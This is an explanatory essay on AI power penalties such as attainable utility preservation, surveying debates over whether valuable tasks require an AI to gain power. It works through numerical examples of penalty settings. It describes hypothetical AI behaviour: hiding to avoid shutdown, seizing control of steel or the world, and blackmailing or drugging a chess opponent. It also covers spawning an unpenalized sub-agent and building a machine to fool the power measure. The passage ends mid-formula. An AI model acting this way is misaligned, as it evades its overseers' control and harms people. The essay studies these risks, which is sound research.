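# Whether Valuable AI Tasks Inherently Require the AI to Gain Power

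## What a power penalty is and what the question asks

A power penalty is a term in an AI system's objective that lowers the system's score in proportion to how much its actions increase its own power. AI safety researchers proposed it to guard against a capable system that pursues a badly described goal, gathers money, computing capacity or influence because these help with almost any goal, and leaves people unable to stop it. Critics doubt the penalty more than the danger. They argue that the work people most want from advanced AI, including building infrastructure, running businesses and securing computer systems, requires resources and influence, so a penalty on power would forbid what makes AI worth having. Defenders reply that an AI can do this work within a fixed budget, or with authority that a person or organisation grants and can take back.

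The worry rests on a thesis that philosophers call instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful, including power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, recall a story by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, about a machine given the harmless task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The machine turns the planet and everyone on it into computing hardware. It has no hostility to people, but it needs the computers for its task.

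### Agents, rewards and attainable utility

In this literature, an agent is anything that observes its situation and chooses what to do next, such as a chess program or a warehouse robot. Its designers express the task as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action, and the agent looks for the course of action with the highest total. Reward functions are hard to write well. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a robotic factory assistant. A mistake in its reward function might send it to the wrong place, which the designers can fix the next day. But a mistake might also lead the robot to break expensive equipment, and correcting the reward function afterward would not repair the damage.

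Alexander Turner, the first author of both papers, measures the damage with a quantity he calls attainable utility, which is how well an agent could achieve a given goal from its present situation if it acted as well as possible. Mathematically, this is the largest total reward the agent can expect from here on, with later rewards usually counting for a little less. The goal doesn't have to be one the agent is pursuing. Someone who sets off on a hike gets further from the airport, so their attainable utility for catching a plane drops whether or not they own a ticket. Plans can also change while attainable utility stays the same. A commenter on the essay *Attainable Utility Theory* gave the example of a taxi driver whose passenger names an address. This changes the driver's route, but if he doesn't mind where the passenger goes, it doesn't change how well he can get what he wants.

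Power extends the same idea from one goal to many. Turner and colleagues define it as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, which their theorems formalize as an average over many reward functions. They give money as an example, since it helps with nearly any goal, and a physically restrained person as the opposite case. Access to computer systems, allies and continued operation also raise power. An agent that someone has switched off can achieve almost nothing, so staying on helps with most goals. An action "seeks power", in their usage, if it leads to situations where the agent has more power than it would have had after some alternative action. This requires neither malice nor ambition. A clerk who learns a second language has gained power in this sense.

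### The penalty

The simplest power penalty takes one line:

score = task reward − c × power gained

The designers choose the constant c. The formula trades task performance against power, so a plan that gains a little power can still score highest if it does the task much better than the others. If c is zero, the agent faces no penalty for gaining power. If c is very large, the agent may do nothing, because most useful acts change what it could do next.

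*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda, describes an early, related idea under the heading "Penalize Influence". It suggested subtracting an agent's empowerment from its reward. Empowerment is a measure from information theory of how much control the agent's actions give it over its surroundings. The paper warned that this would not quite work as written, because empowerment measures how precise the agent's control is and misses how large its effects are. If a bystander writes down everything the agent does, the agent controls the contents of the notebook perfectly and scores the maximum, though it has almost no influence on the world.

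Turner's version, attainable utility preservation, avoids the notebook problem by looking at goals. The designers supply a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random and need have nothing to do with the task. Before each action the agent estimates how well it could pursue each auxiliary goal after taking the action, and how well it could pursue the same goal after doing nothing for one step. Turner and colleagues add up the absolute differences, scale them and subtract them from the reward:

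adjusted reward = task reward − λ × (sum of changes in attainable utility) ÷ (sum of attainable utilities after doing nothing)

The constant λ (lambda) has the same role as c. In one test, on a small grid, the agent could push a crate irretrievably into a corner or take a slightly longer path round it. With a suitable λ it went round, although its reward had no term for crates. Five random auxiliary goals were enough to produce such behaviour, probably because the agent's abilities to achieve different goals rise and fall together. A crate stuck in a corner makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designers meant to specify.

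Two choices in this design matter for valuable work. First, the penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. Suppose the designers are about to switch the agent off and it hides in the factory. Compared with being off, hiding raises its ability to do everything, and a penalty on losses alone would not count that. Second, the penalty compares the agent's actions with doing nothing. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of such measures, repeats the case of a self-driving car entering a bend, where doing nothing means a crash. Doing nothing would not be a neutral baseline for an AI in charge of a company's payroll either, or of anything else that needs constant attention.

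Later work still uses the method as a component. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed λ with a weight that adjusts during operation, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes an extended form of the method one of five objectives, weighted so that limits on impact outrank the task reward whenever the two conflict. This is much stricter than trading impact off against reward. It also strengthens the critics' complaint, since better work on the task cannot justify extra impact.

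Turner says in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), that he has no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power. He also told AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI risk, that he worried more that training might produce a system that pursues something other than the objective its designers wrote. A penalty in the objective does not help if the trained system never adopted that objective.

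### The paperclip agent

Turner illustrates the idea with an agent whose task is to make paperclips. He asks the reader to imagine an ideal penalty on power in the everyday sense, leaving aside whether any formula captures it. Under this penalty, the agent would find narrow ways to make paperclip production more efficient. It would not build lots of factories or copy itself, because both would greatly increase what it could do. It should not sit idle either, because then it would make no paperclips. Small gains in ability are tolerable, so Turner's agent may read a beginner's manual on paperclips, although knowledge is a kind of power.

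The example assumes a well-chosen penalty strictness. Turner's method is to start with a severe penalty and relax it until the agent does something useful. This is safe only if the harmful plans gain far more power than the useful ones, and testing that condition requires numbers.

A power penalty might disappoint a paperclip manufacturer, because such firms grow by building factories. Turner partly concedes this point. He expects agents under an ideal penalty to be uncompetitive at many tasks but to remain competitive at jobs of limited scope, such as construction or answering questions. But the example leaves out who would own the factories, which matters a lot.

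### What "needs power" can mean

Suppose the manufacturer asks an AI to double the firm's output. The firm is the AI's principal, meaning the person or organisation it acts for.

The task uses resources, since the AI runs simulations of the production line on rented computers and the firm buys steel. Using resources does not by itself add to the AI's power, and money the AI has spent can no longer help it do anything else. Turner's original formula would still penalize this loss, because it covers losses as well as gains, but a penalty on gains alone would not.

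The AI may also hold delegated authority, a right to decide or spend on the principal's behalf that the principal can withdraw. It has this authority if, for example, it orders machines and signs with suppliers on the firm's account. While the arrangement lasts, the AI can do more than before, so its power has risen in the ordinary sense. Whether a penalty applies depends on how the AI got the authority, because Turner's formula compares acting with doing nothing at the same moment. If the firm opens a purchasing account for the AI regardless of what the AI does, the account adds nothing to the penalty. If the AI has to persuade the firm to open one, asking gives it more power than staying silent would, and the penalty applies.

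The critics' case depends most on retained power, meaning power that stays with the AI when the task ends or the principal withdraws its authority. For example, once the factories are running, the AI may still have the supplier logins and a bank mandate that nobody cancelled. Perhaps a copy of it also runs on the machine controllers and no one at the firm knows how to remove it. An account of what an AI keeps also has to include whatever it has set running, because Naiff and Goel report that an agent can escape a limit on its own growth by creating a second agent, outside its control, to which the limit does not apply.

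If the AI designs factories that the firm owns, the firm gains power, which Turner's penalty does not directly count. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) makes a related point, that measures like Turner's track the options an agent's actions close off for the agent, not what people are able to do. Some researchers have therefore proposed that the AI increase human power instead. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) defines this power much as Turner does, as the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. An AI with that objective could build the factories, provided the people concerned ended up controlling them.

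### What "inherently require" can mean

Taken strictly, the claim is that an AI cannot do a valuable task at all without gaining power. A single workable plan that leaves the AI no more powerful refutes the claim for that task. Turner expects most realistic tasks to have such a plan, or one that comes close, though the paperclip example only illustrates this and does not prove it. The wording of the task also matters. "Make a hundred paperclips" is a bounded task, one that an agent can finish with limited effort and resources. "Make as many paperclips as possible" has no finishing point, because the agent could always build another factory.

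A weaker claim is that the task can be done without gaining power, but the best way of doing it gains some. The question is then how much worse the best plan allowed by the penalty is than the best plan overall. Even the weaker claim is false for some tasks. On AXRP, Turner described an agent that can teleport to every place on earth but one, and could spend an extra moment upgrading its device to reach the last place too. The upgrade would increase its power, but for most destinations it would waste time.

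In the remaining version, each task might have a good low-power plan, but firms that let their AI gain power might still outcompete firms that do not. Turner finds this persuasive, which is one reason he became less hopeful about ambitious uses of his own method. He imagines a knob that sets how much impact an AI may have. Many companies each decide independently how far to turn it, and it takes only one to turn it too far. "I expect that knob to get turned too far in that world," he told AXRP. If he is right, the problem is the companies' incentives, and any solution would have to cover all of them.

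Arguments about the penalty can easily confuse these claims. Sensible defenders of the penalty accept that every large project consumes resources. It is reasonable to conjecture that a firm might grow faster if its AI could accumulate capital, but evidence for this would not show that making paperclips requires an AI to own anything. The penalty would fail outright if valuable work could not be done unless the AI kept power afterwards, and evidence for that claim has to come from examining particular kinds of work.

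### Four questions for a real case

For any real deployment, four questions separate the cases:

1. What money and compute does the AI use, and who sets the limit? A budget that the AI cannot raise by itself is a different thing from an income that grows with its success.
2. What access does it have? This covers passwords, data, networks and physical equipment. Access can matter more than money, since an administrator's login costs nothing and opens a great many doors.
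3. What authority does it hold over people and contracts? An AI that drafts a contract for a manager to sign has much less than one that signs, hires or gives instructions itself.
4. What is left with the AI at the end? Money, accounts, running copies and people who have come to depend on it all count, and so does any practical obstacle to switching it off.

The last question is the hardest for outsiders to answer. Budgets and permissions leave records, but a firm may not discover what its AI has kept until it tries to take the work back.

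## The argument that ambitious work needs power

Critics mostly defend their view with an argument about plans, which does not depend on how any particular AI system behaves. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gives a version of it in Raemon's *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022), a dialogue paraphrased and partly fictionalized from a real conversation. Wentworth imagines ranking every possible plan for curing cancer by how likely it is to work. Most possible plans fail. He claims that most of those that might succeed include acquiring resources, because a project that hard needs them. He adds that most ways of acquiring resources are bad for people, since human values are complicated and there are far more ways to violate them than to respect them.

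Wentworth thinks the danger comes from the difficulty of searching for a good plan, so it affects even an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. A careful user could read the oracle's plans and reject the bad ones, but would have to recognize which were bad and might have to read a very large number before reaching a good one.

He does not discuss power penalties. To turn his claim into an objection to them, a critic needs five premises:

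1. The work people most want from advanced AI is ambitious, meaning that it is hard and depends on events in the outside world.
2. Most plans that would accomplish ambitious work involve gaining resources or influence.
3. An AI capable of the work would also be good at gaining power and inclined to do so.
4. A penalty strict enough to prevent disasters would rule out the plans that work.
5. Nobody can get the same results by giving AI systems smaller or more limited tasks.

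If all five are true, an AI under a power penalty cannot do the work people most want from it.

### Which tasks are ambitious enough

In a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo tested Wentworth's reasoning on nine tasks, listed roughly in order of ambition: beating a grandmaster at chess, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company, curing cancer, founding a ten-trillion-dollar company, taking over the United States, solving the alignment problem (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and taking over the galaxy. The reasoning has the same structure for every task. It clearly fails for chess, since chess programs beat grandmasters without gaining power. Ngo thought it very probably failed for the poem, and guessed that it failed for the Riemann hypothesis too.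 For the sake of argument, he accepted it for taking over the galaxy. Anyone who applies the reasoning to curing cancer therefore has to explain why that task is more like taking over the galaxy than like winning at chess, and Ngo did not find an explanation in the dialogue.

A commenter called DaemonicSigil guessed that whether an AI can do a task safely depends mostly on how easy the task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Chess is easy for a computer and isolated. The Riemann hypothesis is hard but isolated, so a safe system could probably prove it. Starting a billion-dollar company is hard and closely tied to the real world. Ngo accepted most of this but asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at tasks half as hard or ten times as hard. DaemonicSigil replied that nobody knows the exact threshold, but that building a company that sells a real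 product against established competitors is well above it. A specialized program might make a billion dollars by trading shares, but such a company has to outwit its competitors, and an AI that can do that is close to one that could outwit people in general.

The reply gives a reason why a capable business AI might be dangerous, but it doesn't show that the business requires the AI to gain power, because an AI that can outwit people doesn't necessarily need to. DaemonicSigil also noted that by "dangerous" they meant a system that realizes it could do better by betraying its makers, whether or not it is strong enough to succeed.

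Isolation is still a useful test, and another commenter, Garrett Baker, explained why it works for chess. A chess program deals only with positions on a board, and its designers can state its goal exactly. If an AI also knows about the world beyond the board, it can choose among far more actions, and its designers will find it much harder to state the goal completely. Baker thought a specialized system might even cure cancer, if researchers could pose the problem in an environment simple enough to specify fully.

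So it matters how much valuable work is isolated. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) sorts tasks by a related property, whether they require a system to make and carry out plans using a broad understanding of the world, including how power works. Translating languages and classifying proteins did not seem to require this, at least at the level systems had reached by 2021, but creating and selling profitable products, running successful experiments and achieving political goals seemed to benefit from it. The premise that the most valuable work is ambitious therefore holds for much of what companies and governments want, with large exceptions such as mathematics.

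### Whether working plans have to gain power

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, defended Wentworth against the ladder. He said that if someone told him to be the best at chess, he would get a copy of Stockfish, a strong chess program, instead of studying chess, and if that were not enough he would acquire resources. He expected a powerful general AI to reason the same way, and perhaps to get rid of its opponents. He allowed that an agent will simply solve a problem if it already has enough resources and sees a way to do it, but he thought this exception mostly did not apply to "anything really worth doing".

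This exception helps the defenders of a penalty a good deal, because the AI's principal chooses what resources it starts with. A health ministry that wants a cancer drug can pay for the computing time, send the AI's designs to existing laboratories and fund the trials from its own budget. The plan uses enormous resources, and the ministry may have to raise more, but none of them need ever belong to the AI. Mowshowitz's point still applies if the principal provides too little. The AI then has a reason to get more by its own means, unless it can ask and someone is there to answer.

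Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, raised another problem with plans that an AI hands over to people. The world is too large and chaotic for anyone to write out a full plan in advance. In a program of biological experiments, each result determines which experiment to do next, so a complete plan would have to cover every combination of results and would soon be too long to write. A workable plan needs someone to reason and make decisions along the way. If the AI does this, it needs some authority while the work lasts. Soares's point is a good reason to expect ambitious projects to delegate authority to an AI, but not a reason to think the AI must keep that authority when the projects end.

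The ranking in Wentworth's list also matters, because the plan most likely to succeed can do much more harm than one that is merely good. Another commenter, Ruby, pointed out that even chess would be unsafe if an arbitrarily powerful system played it with the sole goal of beating the grandmaster. The system might gather computing power to check its moves, protect its servers against anyone who tried to switch it off, and drug its opponent. Martin Randall imagined an oracle whose most reliable plan was to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster would realize that the machine knew about his affair, and lose on purpose. Another commenter, Gavin, suggested that the easiest way to found a billion-dollar company is probably to build a modest software company and then cause hyperinflation.

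Ngo agreed that systems of this kind would complete their tasks more reliably, but he claimed that a task can be done very well without them, so training an AI to do it very well need not produce one. His point is compatible with the weaker claim that the best plan gains some power, which the power-seeking theorems formalize. A very good plan is usually enough for a customer who wants a drug that works, but it may not be enough for a company trying to beat a rival.

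### Whether an AI able to do the work would seek power

Critics can fall back on an argument about the AI systems that carry out the plans, rather than the plans themselves. They can grant that a low-power plan for curing cancer may exist, but argue that any AI clever enough to find it would also be clever and independent enough to take control.

Ngo's answer was about comparative advantage. He did not expect an AI that makes major scientific discoveries to be as narrow as a chess program, but he hoped that, relative to humans, it would be much better at science than at taking over the world. He pointed to human evolution, which produced a general intelligence better suited to building civilizations than to mathematics, so people took over the planet before anyone had proved the Riemann hypothesis. An AI developed for research might have the opposite strengths.

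Michael St. Jules objected that the order of events is weak evidence, since people may have dominated the planet first because they cared about that more than about mathematics. A fair comparison would estimate how long each would have taken if it had been humanity's main goal. The objection weakens the analogy but not the hope about AI, because developers decide what they train a system to do. Ngo himself limited that hope, saying that at some point systems become so general that they could easily take over the world even if that were not their strongest skill. He wanted to know whether his reasoning would hold for the first systems able to do the important tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thinks it will not, because he considers intelligence and agency very strongly linked. Ngo was less sure, since evolution selected people much more heavily for agency than for abstract thought.

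The history of AI gives Ngo some support. In a written statement for his debate with Yudkowsky, which appears in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he begins by observing that systems far less general than experts expected had solved several of the field's grand challenges. People once regarded chess as the height of human reasoning, but the algorithm that mastered it is nearly useless for anything else. Carlsmith similarly observes that people have often predicted an AI would need some ability to do a task because humans use it, and he thinks the record of such predictions is quite poor.

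Chess is weak evidence about companies or cancer, however, because it has fixed rules and a complete description of every position. Carlsmith's example of self-driving cars is better. The cars of 2021 drove in traffic with little of the broad understanding of their surroundings that someone might have expected them to need. But a car can do very few things. Carlsmith still thought that many of the tasks people want done have parts that only a planning, strategically aware system can do, and that leaving those parts undone would make AI safer and much less useful.

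### What a safe penalty would forbid

In 2019, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, described the general difficulty with measures that limit an AI's impact on the world, which include power penalties. He listed three requirements for such a measure: it should be objective, so that it does not depend on human values; safe, so that it prevents every catastrophe; and useful, so that the AI can still do valuable things. Shah thought it hard to satisfy all three. He expected a strong trade-off between usefulness and the other two requirements, and complained that people proposing such measures usually said little about it.

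A measure of physical change illustrates the conflict. Suppose one AI designs a power station for a city that ordered it, and another builds the same station to run copies of itself. The physical changes are almost identical, so a measure without any information about human wishes would have to allow both or forbid both. Turner's penalty does better because it depends on the AI's own abilities, and the second AI gains a great deal from its station while the first gains almost nothing. But the penalty cannot distinguish good from bad uses of the same power, since an AI that takes control of a computer network to defend it has as much control as one that takes it over to steal from it.

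Turner accepts this and gives two reasons why a penalized agent could still do useful work. First, even a badly written task reward contains some information about what people want, so a penalized paperclip agent still prefers plans that produce some paperclips. Second, because the agent has not gained power over its operators, they can switch it off if they dislike what it is doing, which gives it a reason to act in ways they will accept.

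Yudkowsky and others at MIRI expect that once one group can build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, less careful groups will soon do the same, and one mistake by any of them could be fatal to everyone. They argue that the first careful group will need to use its AI to end this danger, and they call a single act that does so a pivotal act. Yudkowsky's standard example is an AI that destroys the world's GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI. He said he chose a violent example to be frank that such acts are frightening. Turner concedes that his penalty would probably prevent an agent from securing the future single-handedly, since stopping dangerous rivals takes power and the penalty restricts well-intentioned agents as much as others.

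A strict penalty, then, does rule out the plans that would work for a pivotal act. But carrying out a pivotal act means overpowering other people's projects, so gaining power over them is part of the task. On Ngo's ladder, it belongs near the takeover of the United States. Curing cancer doesn't require anyone to lose control of anything, so the penalty's effect on pivotal acts doesn't settle whether a penalized AI could find a cure.

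Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, challenged the assumption that a single actor has to do such work. He described an outcome in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices can use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. He would call this a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each did a part, with some designing the devices and others installing them in their own territory. Critch admitted that a process is usually harder to bring about. He thought it safer, because a laboratory that plans to act alone frightens its rivals into moving faster and has to employ people willing to violate the property of other companies and the borders of other states.

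Yudkowsky doubted that the process was any less alarming. He asked who would control the devices, and what would happen to countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers. His colleague Rob Bensinger worried more about time. He expected an AI to destroy the world within a few years of the first group learning how to build one, unless an act or a process had ended the danger by then. He thought every extra step would slow the careful groups down. Bensinger gave a 2–5% chance that, if anything saves the future, it will be a process. Another participant, who favored gradual approaches, gave planned pivotal acts about the same chance. Neither derived the figure from anything, so the numbers show little more than how far apart the two sides were.

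Critch's answer does change what kind of AI is needed. Under a pivotal process, states and companies hold the power, and their AI systems could design equipment and find security flaws without controlling any of it. The penalty then sacrifices little useful work, provided that many governments can agree and build faster than the danger grows. The critics have reason to be pessimistic about that.

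### Giving the AI a smaller job

Yudkowsky has also explored a more modest kind of AI. The article *Task-directed AGI* on Arbital, an AI alignment reference site to which he contributed heavily, describes a system that follows a series of human orders, each a bounded task. If someone asks it to paint a car pink, it should paint one car and then have no reason to continue. The article contrasts this with what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a sovereign, an AI that acts on its own in pursuit of long-term goals.

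The proposal has several advantages. The AI can ask its users questions before and during a task. Its designers can in principle limit its powers to what the task requires, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as much as it could. Describing a safe cure for cancer is still difficult, but it may be easier than describing everything that people value.

A bounded task can still require a great deal of power, because an AI can need large means to reach a goal that has a clear end. Arbital says task-directed systems should remain capable of pivotal acts, and suggests that the restriction might reduce the difficulty of safe AI only from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Arbital also warns that such a system would tempt its users for as long as they had it, because they decide what it does next, but this concern is about the users' power rather than the AI's.

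In the discussion below the article, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected that the system would operate at an enormous disadvantage because people would have to take part in every medium-term and long-term decision, which would soon become impractical. People might also need advice from other AI systems to make those decisions, and those systems would need human decisions too, so he feared that the human effort could grow exponentially. He preferred an AI that predicts what its user would say and only occasionally asks. Yudkowsky answered that predicting people well enough is probably much harder than building a cautious AI that can make a burrito on request.

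Their disagreement is partly about power. In Christiano's version, the user keeps formal authority, the recognized right to make the decisions. But the AI makes most of them based on its own predictions, so it gains real authority, which is effective control over decisions. His design is attractive for its speed, which comes from no longer involving people in each step.

Carlsmith suggests that several systems could divide up an ambitious job, such as a chief executive's long-term planning. One system predicts how a plan would affect the company's earnings. Another proposes plans that the first predicts will do well. A third estimates whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the plan into smaller tasks for further systems. No single component is trying to maximize the company's earnings. People could also limit what the whole can do by doing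 some of the parts themselves, including the checking.

Dividing the work among components does not remove the planning. Carlsmith points out that the components together form a system designed to plan strategically for the company. A penalty on each component could therefore miss power that the whole group gains. Someone has to measure the group's power, including what it can sign, spend and start, because no single component's score contains that information.

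Designers can also limit which plans an AI considers. An AI that plans for an electricity grid, for example, could compare ways of meeting demand and never consider a plan in which it gains power. Wentworth's argument would not apply to this AI, because his list contains every possible plan. The approach suits a grid because engineers can write down most of the useful actions, such as starting a generator or rerouting a load. It suits a new company less well, since much of a founder's work is to think of actions that nobody has listed. Baker's condition for chess applies here too, since a narrower set of actions makes it easier to keep power-gaining plans out without losing the good ones.

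The premise that nobody can divide or limit ambitious work is therefore too strong. A more defensible claim is that the limits require time and human attention, and that these demands grow as the work becomes less predictable.

### Market pressure

Competition may push developers to abandon a limit that puts them at a disadvantage. Turner made a version of this point about companies that set an AI's permitted impact too high. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argue in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that customer demand also gives developers strong incentives to build agents that can accomplish a broad set of goals. Power helps with almost any goal, so these agents would have reasons to acquire it, which could make them harder to control.

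The first step is economically convincing, since one system that can handle bookings, accounts and programming sells better than three that cannot share work. But a product with many uses differs from an agent that has many goals at once, because a million customers can each give the same model one limited task and limited permissions. The incentive Hendrycks and Mazeika describe becomes strong when a single running system does a wide and changing set of jobs for one customer and keeps its access between them, which is convenient for the customer. Their paper also recommends the principle of least privilege, an established rule of safe design under which an agent should have only the permissions and power its tasks need. This rule restrains general agents much less than narrow ones, because a general agent may regularly need permissions that a narrow agent never uses.

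Carlsmith quotes the writer Gwern Branwen on the strength of demand for AI agents. Branwen argues that people want money rather than good advice about which shares to buy, and would rather be driven somewhere than given directions. He expects regulation and the fear of rare disasters to slow the spread of AI agents without removing the pressure to use them. Meeting this demand doesn't require the AI to own the money or keep the car. The demand does, however, create pressure to reduce human supervision. Carlsmith expects human participation to slow AI systems down more and more as they become faster and more sophisticated, so a company gains something each time it removes a step that needs human approval.

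## A worked example of which plans a power penalty forbids

Simple arithmetic can test the critics' premise that a penalty strict enough to prevent disasters also rules out the plans that work. Suppose an AI with the task of making paperclips can do nothing, tune the existing production line, build factories, or seize control of the world's steel. Each plan has a power gain and a value, which is how well it does on the task as the designers wrote it. Seizing control has the highest value because the written task rewards only paperclips. The AI chooses the plan with the highest value minus c times power gain, where c sets how strict the penalty is. The numbers here are invented.

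| Plan | Power gain | Value | Score at c = 0.1 | Score at c = 1 | Score at c = 5 | Score at c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tune the line | 1 | 10 | 9.9 | 9 | 5 | −10 |
| Build factories | 10 | 40 | 39 | 30 | −10 | −160 |
| Seize control | 200 | 100 | 80 | −100 | −900 | −3,900 |

The AI seizes control at c = 0.1, builds factories at c = 1, only tunes the line at c = 5, and does nothing at c = 20. Seizing control yields 60 more points of value than building factories but also 190 more points of power, so the AI prefers the factories once c exceeds 60 ÷ 190, or about 0.32. The factories yield 30 more points of value than tuning and 9 more of power, so the AI prefers tuning once c exceeds 30 ÷ 9, or about 3.33. Between those two values it builds the factories, so a penalty can prevent a takeover and still allow an ambitious plan. The designers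 could be wrong about c by a factor of several without causing a disaster.

The comparison depends on the benefit each further unit of power adds, not on the average benefit per unit. *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (Turner, as TurnTrout, 2020) gives the example of someone who can earn $20 by mowing a lawn for an hour or $45 by delivering newspapers for four hours. Delivering newspapers pays $11.25 an hour on average, but the three extra hours bring in only $25, about $8.33 each, so a person who values an hour at $10 should mow the lawn.

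### When no setting selects the factories

Now suppose that building the factories raises the AI's power by 100 instead of 10, perhaps because the AI keeps control of them afterward. Their value is still 40. Building them beats tuning the line only if c is below about 0.30, and beats seizing control only if c is above 0.6. No choice of c meets both conditions, so the AI never builds the factories.

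The AI also switches abruptly from tuning the line to seizing control when c falls below about 0.45. At c = 0.46, tuning scores about 9.5 and seizing control scores 8. At c = 0.44, tuning scores about 9.6 and seizing control scores 12. Designers who gradually lowered the penalty, hoping for something more useful than a tuned production line, would go straight from tuning to a takeover.

The general rule can be shown on a graph where each plan is a point, with power gain on the horizontal axis and value on the vertical axis. A string stretched over the top of the points, from doing nothing to the plan with the highest value, traces the upper concave boundary. A penalty of this form can select a plan only if the plan lies on that boundary, and the plan wins when c is between the slopes of the string on either side of it. In the original example the factories lie on the boundary, and they win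 when c is between 0.32 and 3.33. If their power gain were 100 instead, the string would pass above them at a height of about 55. Their value is only 40, so no value of c would select them.

Optimization researchers know this limit well because a power penalty is a weighted sum of two objectives. In *ParetoChat*, a study of software for balancing conflicting business goals, Ceyhan (2026) notes that weighted sums generally find only the compromises on such a boundary. In *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026), the weighted sum switched between the two extreme solutions when every compromise lay on the wrong side of the line joining them. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) calls the method problematic for anyone who does not know the shape of the trade-off in advance. Designers of an advanced AI probably wouldn't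 know that shape.

The critics' objection therefore holds for some valuable tasks and fails for others, and a project's size doesn't determine which. With the other numbers unchanged, the AI could still choose the factories if they raised its power by 60, but not by 70. The choice also depends on how much power the alternatives would give the AI. If seizing control raised its power by 400 instead of 200, the AI would choose the factories at some values of c even with a power gain of 100.

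The AI's choice depends most on how much the takeover is worth. Suppose the task is to make as many paperclips as possible, so that seizing control is worth 10,000. The AI then seizes control at any c below 50 and does nothing at any c above it, so it never chooses even to tune the line. A commenter raised an extreme version of this problem, a plan with enormous impact and far more enormous utility, and Turner replied that his results assume utility has an upper limit. If the customer instead wants a fixed number of paperclips, worth 40 points, and extra ones count for nothing, seizing control is also worth only 40. The factories then beat it at every positive c, even though their power gain is 100, and they beat tuning when c is below about 0.30.

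### Limits instead of prices

The jump comes from penalizing every unit of power equally, and designers could use a different rule. The simplest is a cap, under which the AI picks the most valuable plan whose power gain stays within a limit. Since the factories' power gain is 100, any cap from 100 up to just under 200 selects them. Turner proved that a cap can select every plan that a penalty can, and sometimes others too.

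He still preferred the penalty, because it tends to keep the AI further from choosing catastrophic plans. Suppose we add a fifth plan, bribing the regulators, with a power gain of 150 and a value of 45. Under a cap of 150, the AI would choose bribery because it is worth 5 points more than the factories, but under a penalty it never would, because bribery lies far below the string.

Another option is to judge each plan by its largest shortfall from an ideal. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) describes this rule, called Chebyshev scalarization, as a way to find compromises that weighted sums miss. Suppose the ideal is a value of 100 with no power gain, and each point of power counts half as much as a missing point of value. The factories with a power gain of 100 then have a worst shortfall of 60, compared with 90 for tuning the line and 100 for seizing control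 or doing nothing, so the AI builds the factories. The critics' objection is weaker against these rules than against a simple penalty, but designers still have to choose the limit or the weights, and a mistake can still allow a takeover.

A formal result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) somewhat supports the idea of a useful middle setting. A sufficiently capable agent that maximizes an imperfect reward causes a catastrophe, unless the designers have specified the reward in astronomical detail. If they constrain the agent's capabilities enough, a suitable imperfect reward lets it do better than people currently manage. But the guaranteed improvement could be much smaller than curing cancer.

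### The ten-times condition

Turner's method of starting with a strict penalty and relaxing it works only if it allows useful plans well before catastrophic ones. He requires the penalty for catastrophic plans to be at least, say, ten times the penalty for whichever plan the designers want that gains the most power.

The figure of ten is an example, and the TurnTrout post gives the calculation behind it. With all values on a scale from 0 to 1, the calculation divides the power gain of the least power-gaining catastrophe by that of the most power-gaining acceptable plan, then multiplies the result by the difference in value between the best and worst acceptable plans. If catastrophes gain ten times as much power and the difference in value is 0.3, the answer is 3. Once c is low enough to produce an acceptable plan, the designers would have to cut it to a third of that level before a catastrophic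 plan could win.

In the original paperclip example, the calculation gives 20 × 0.3 = 6. The actual margin is larger, about 10.6, because the formula is designed to be cautious. If the factories' power gain is 100, seizing control gains only twice as much power, and the calculation gives 0.6. A result below 1 guarantees nothing, and in this case the designers would in fact go straight past the factories.

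The margin is relative, so designers can't use it to choose a starting setting, and an arbitrary one might already be in the catastrophic range. Turner suggested starting with an allowance equal to the impact of making one paperclip and raising it by the same amount each time. He admitted that any estimate of the ratio for a real AI would be informal. Designers would need to know roughly how much power the AI would gain from the least conspicuous catastrophe, which is much harder to estimate than the values in a worked example.

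### Penalizing the agent's ability to do its own task

All of this assumes that someone can measure power gain. Turner's early method measured it through the agent's ability to achieve auxiliary goals, and he worried that a very capable agent could cheat. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is survival. The agent could build a machine that watches its behavior and restricts the agent whenever it tries to maximize survival. The agent's measured ability to survive would stay the same while its real power grew.

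His answer in 2020 was to measure the agent's ability to do its own task. An agent gains power, he reasoned, in order to pursue its own goal better, and it cannot improve at that goal without improving at that goal. The formula is:

adjusted reward = task reward − λ × max(A − B, 0) ÷ (C − D)

- A is the agent's expected attainable utility for its own task after the action.
- B is the same quantity after one step of doing nothing.
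- C is its attainable utility now.
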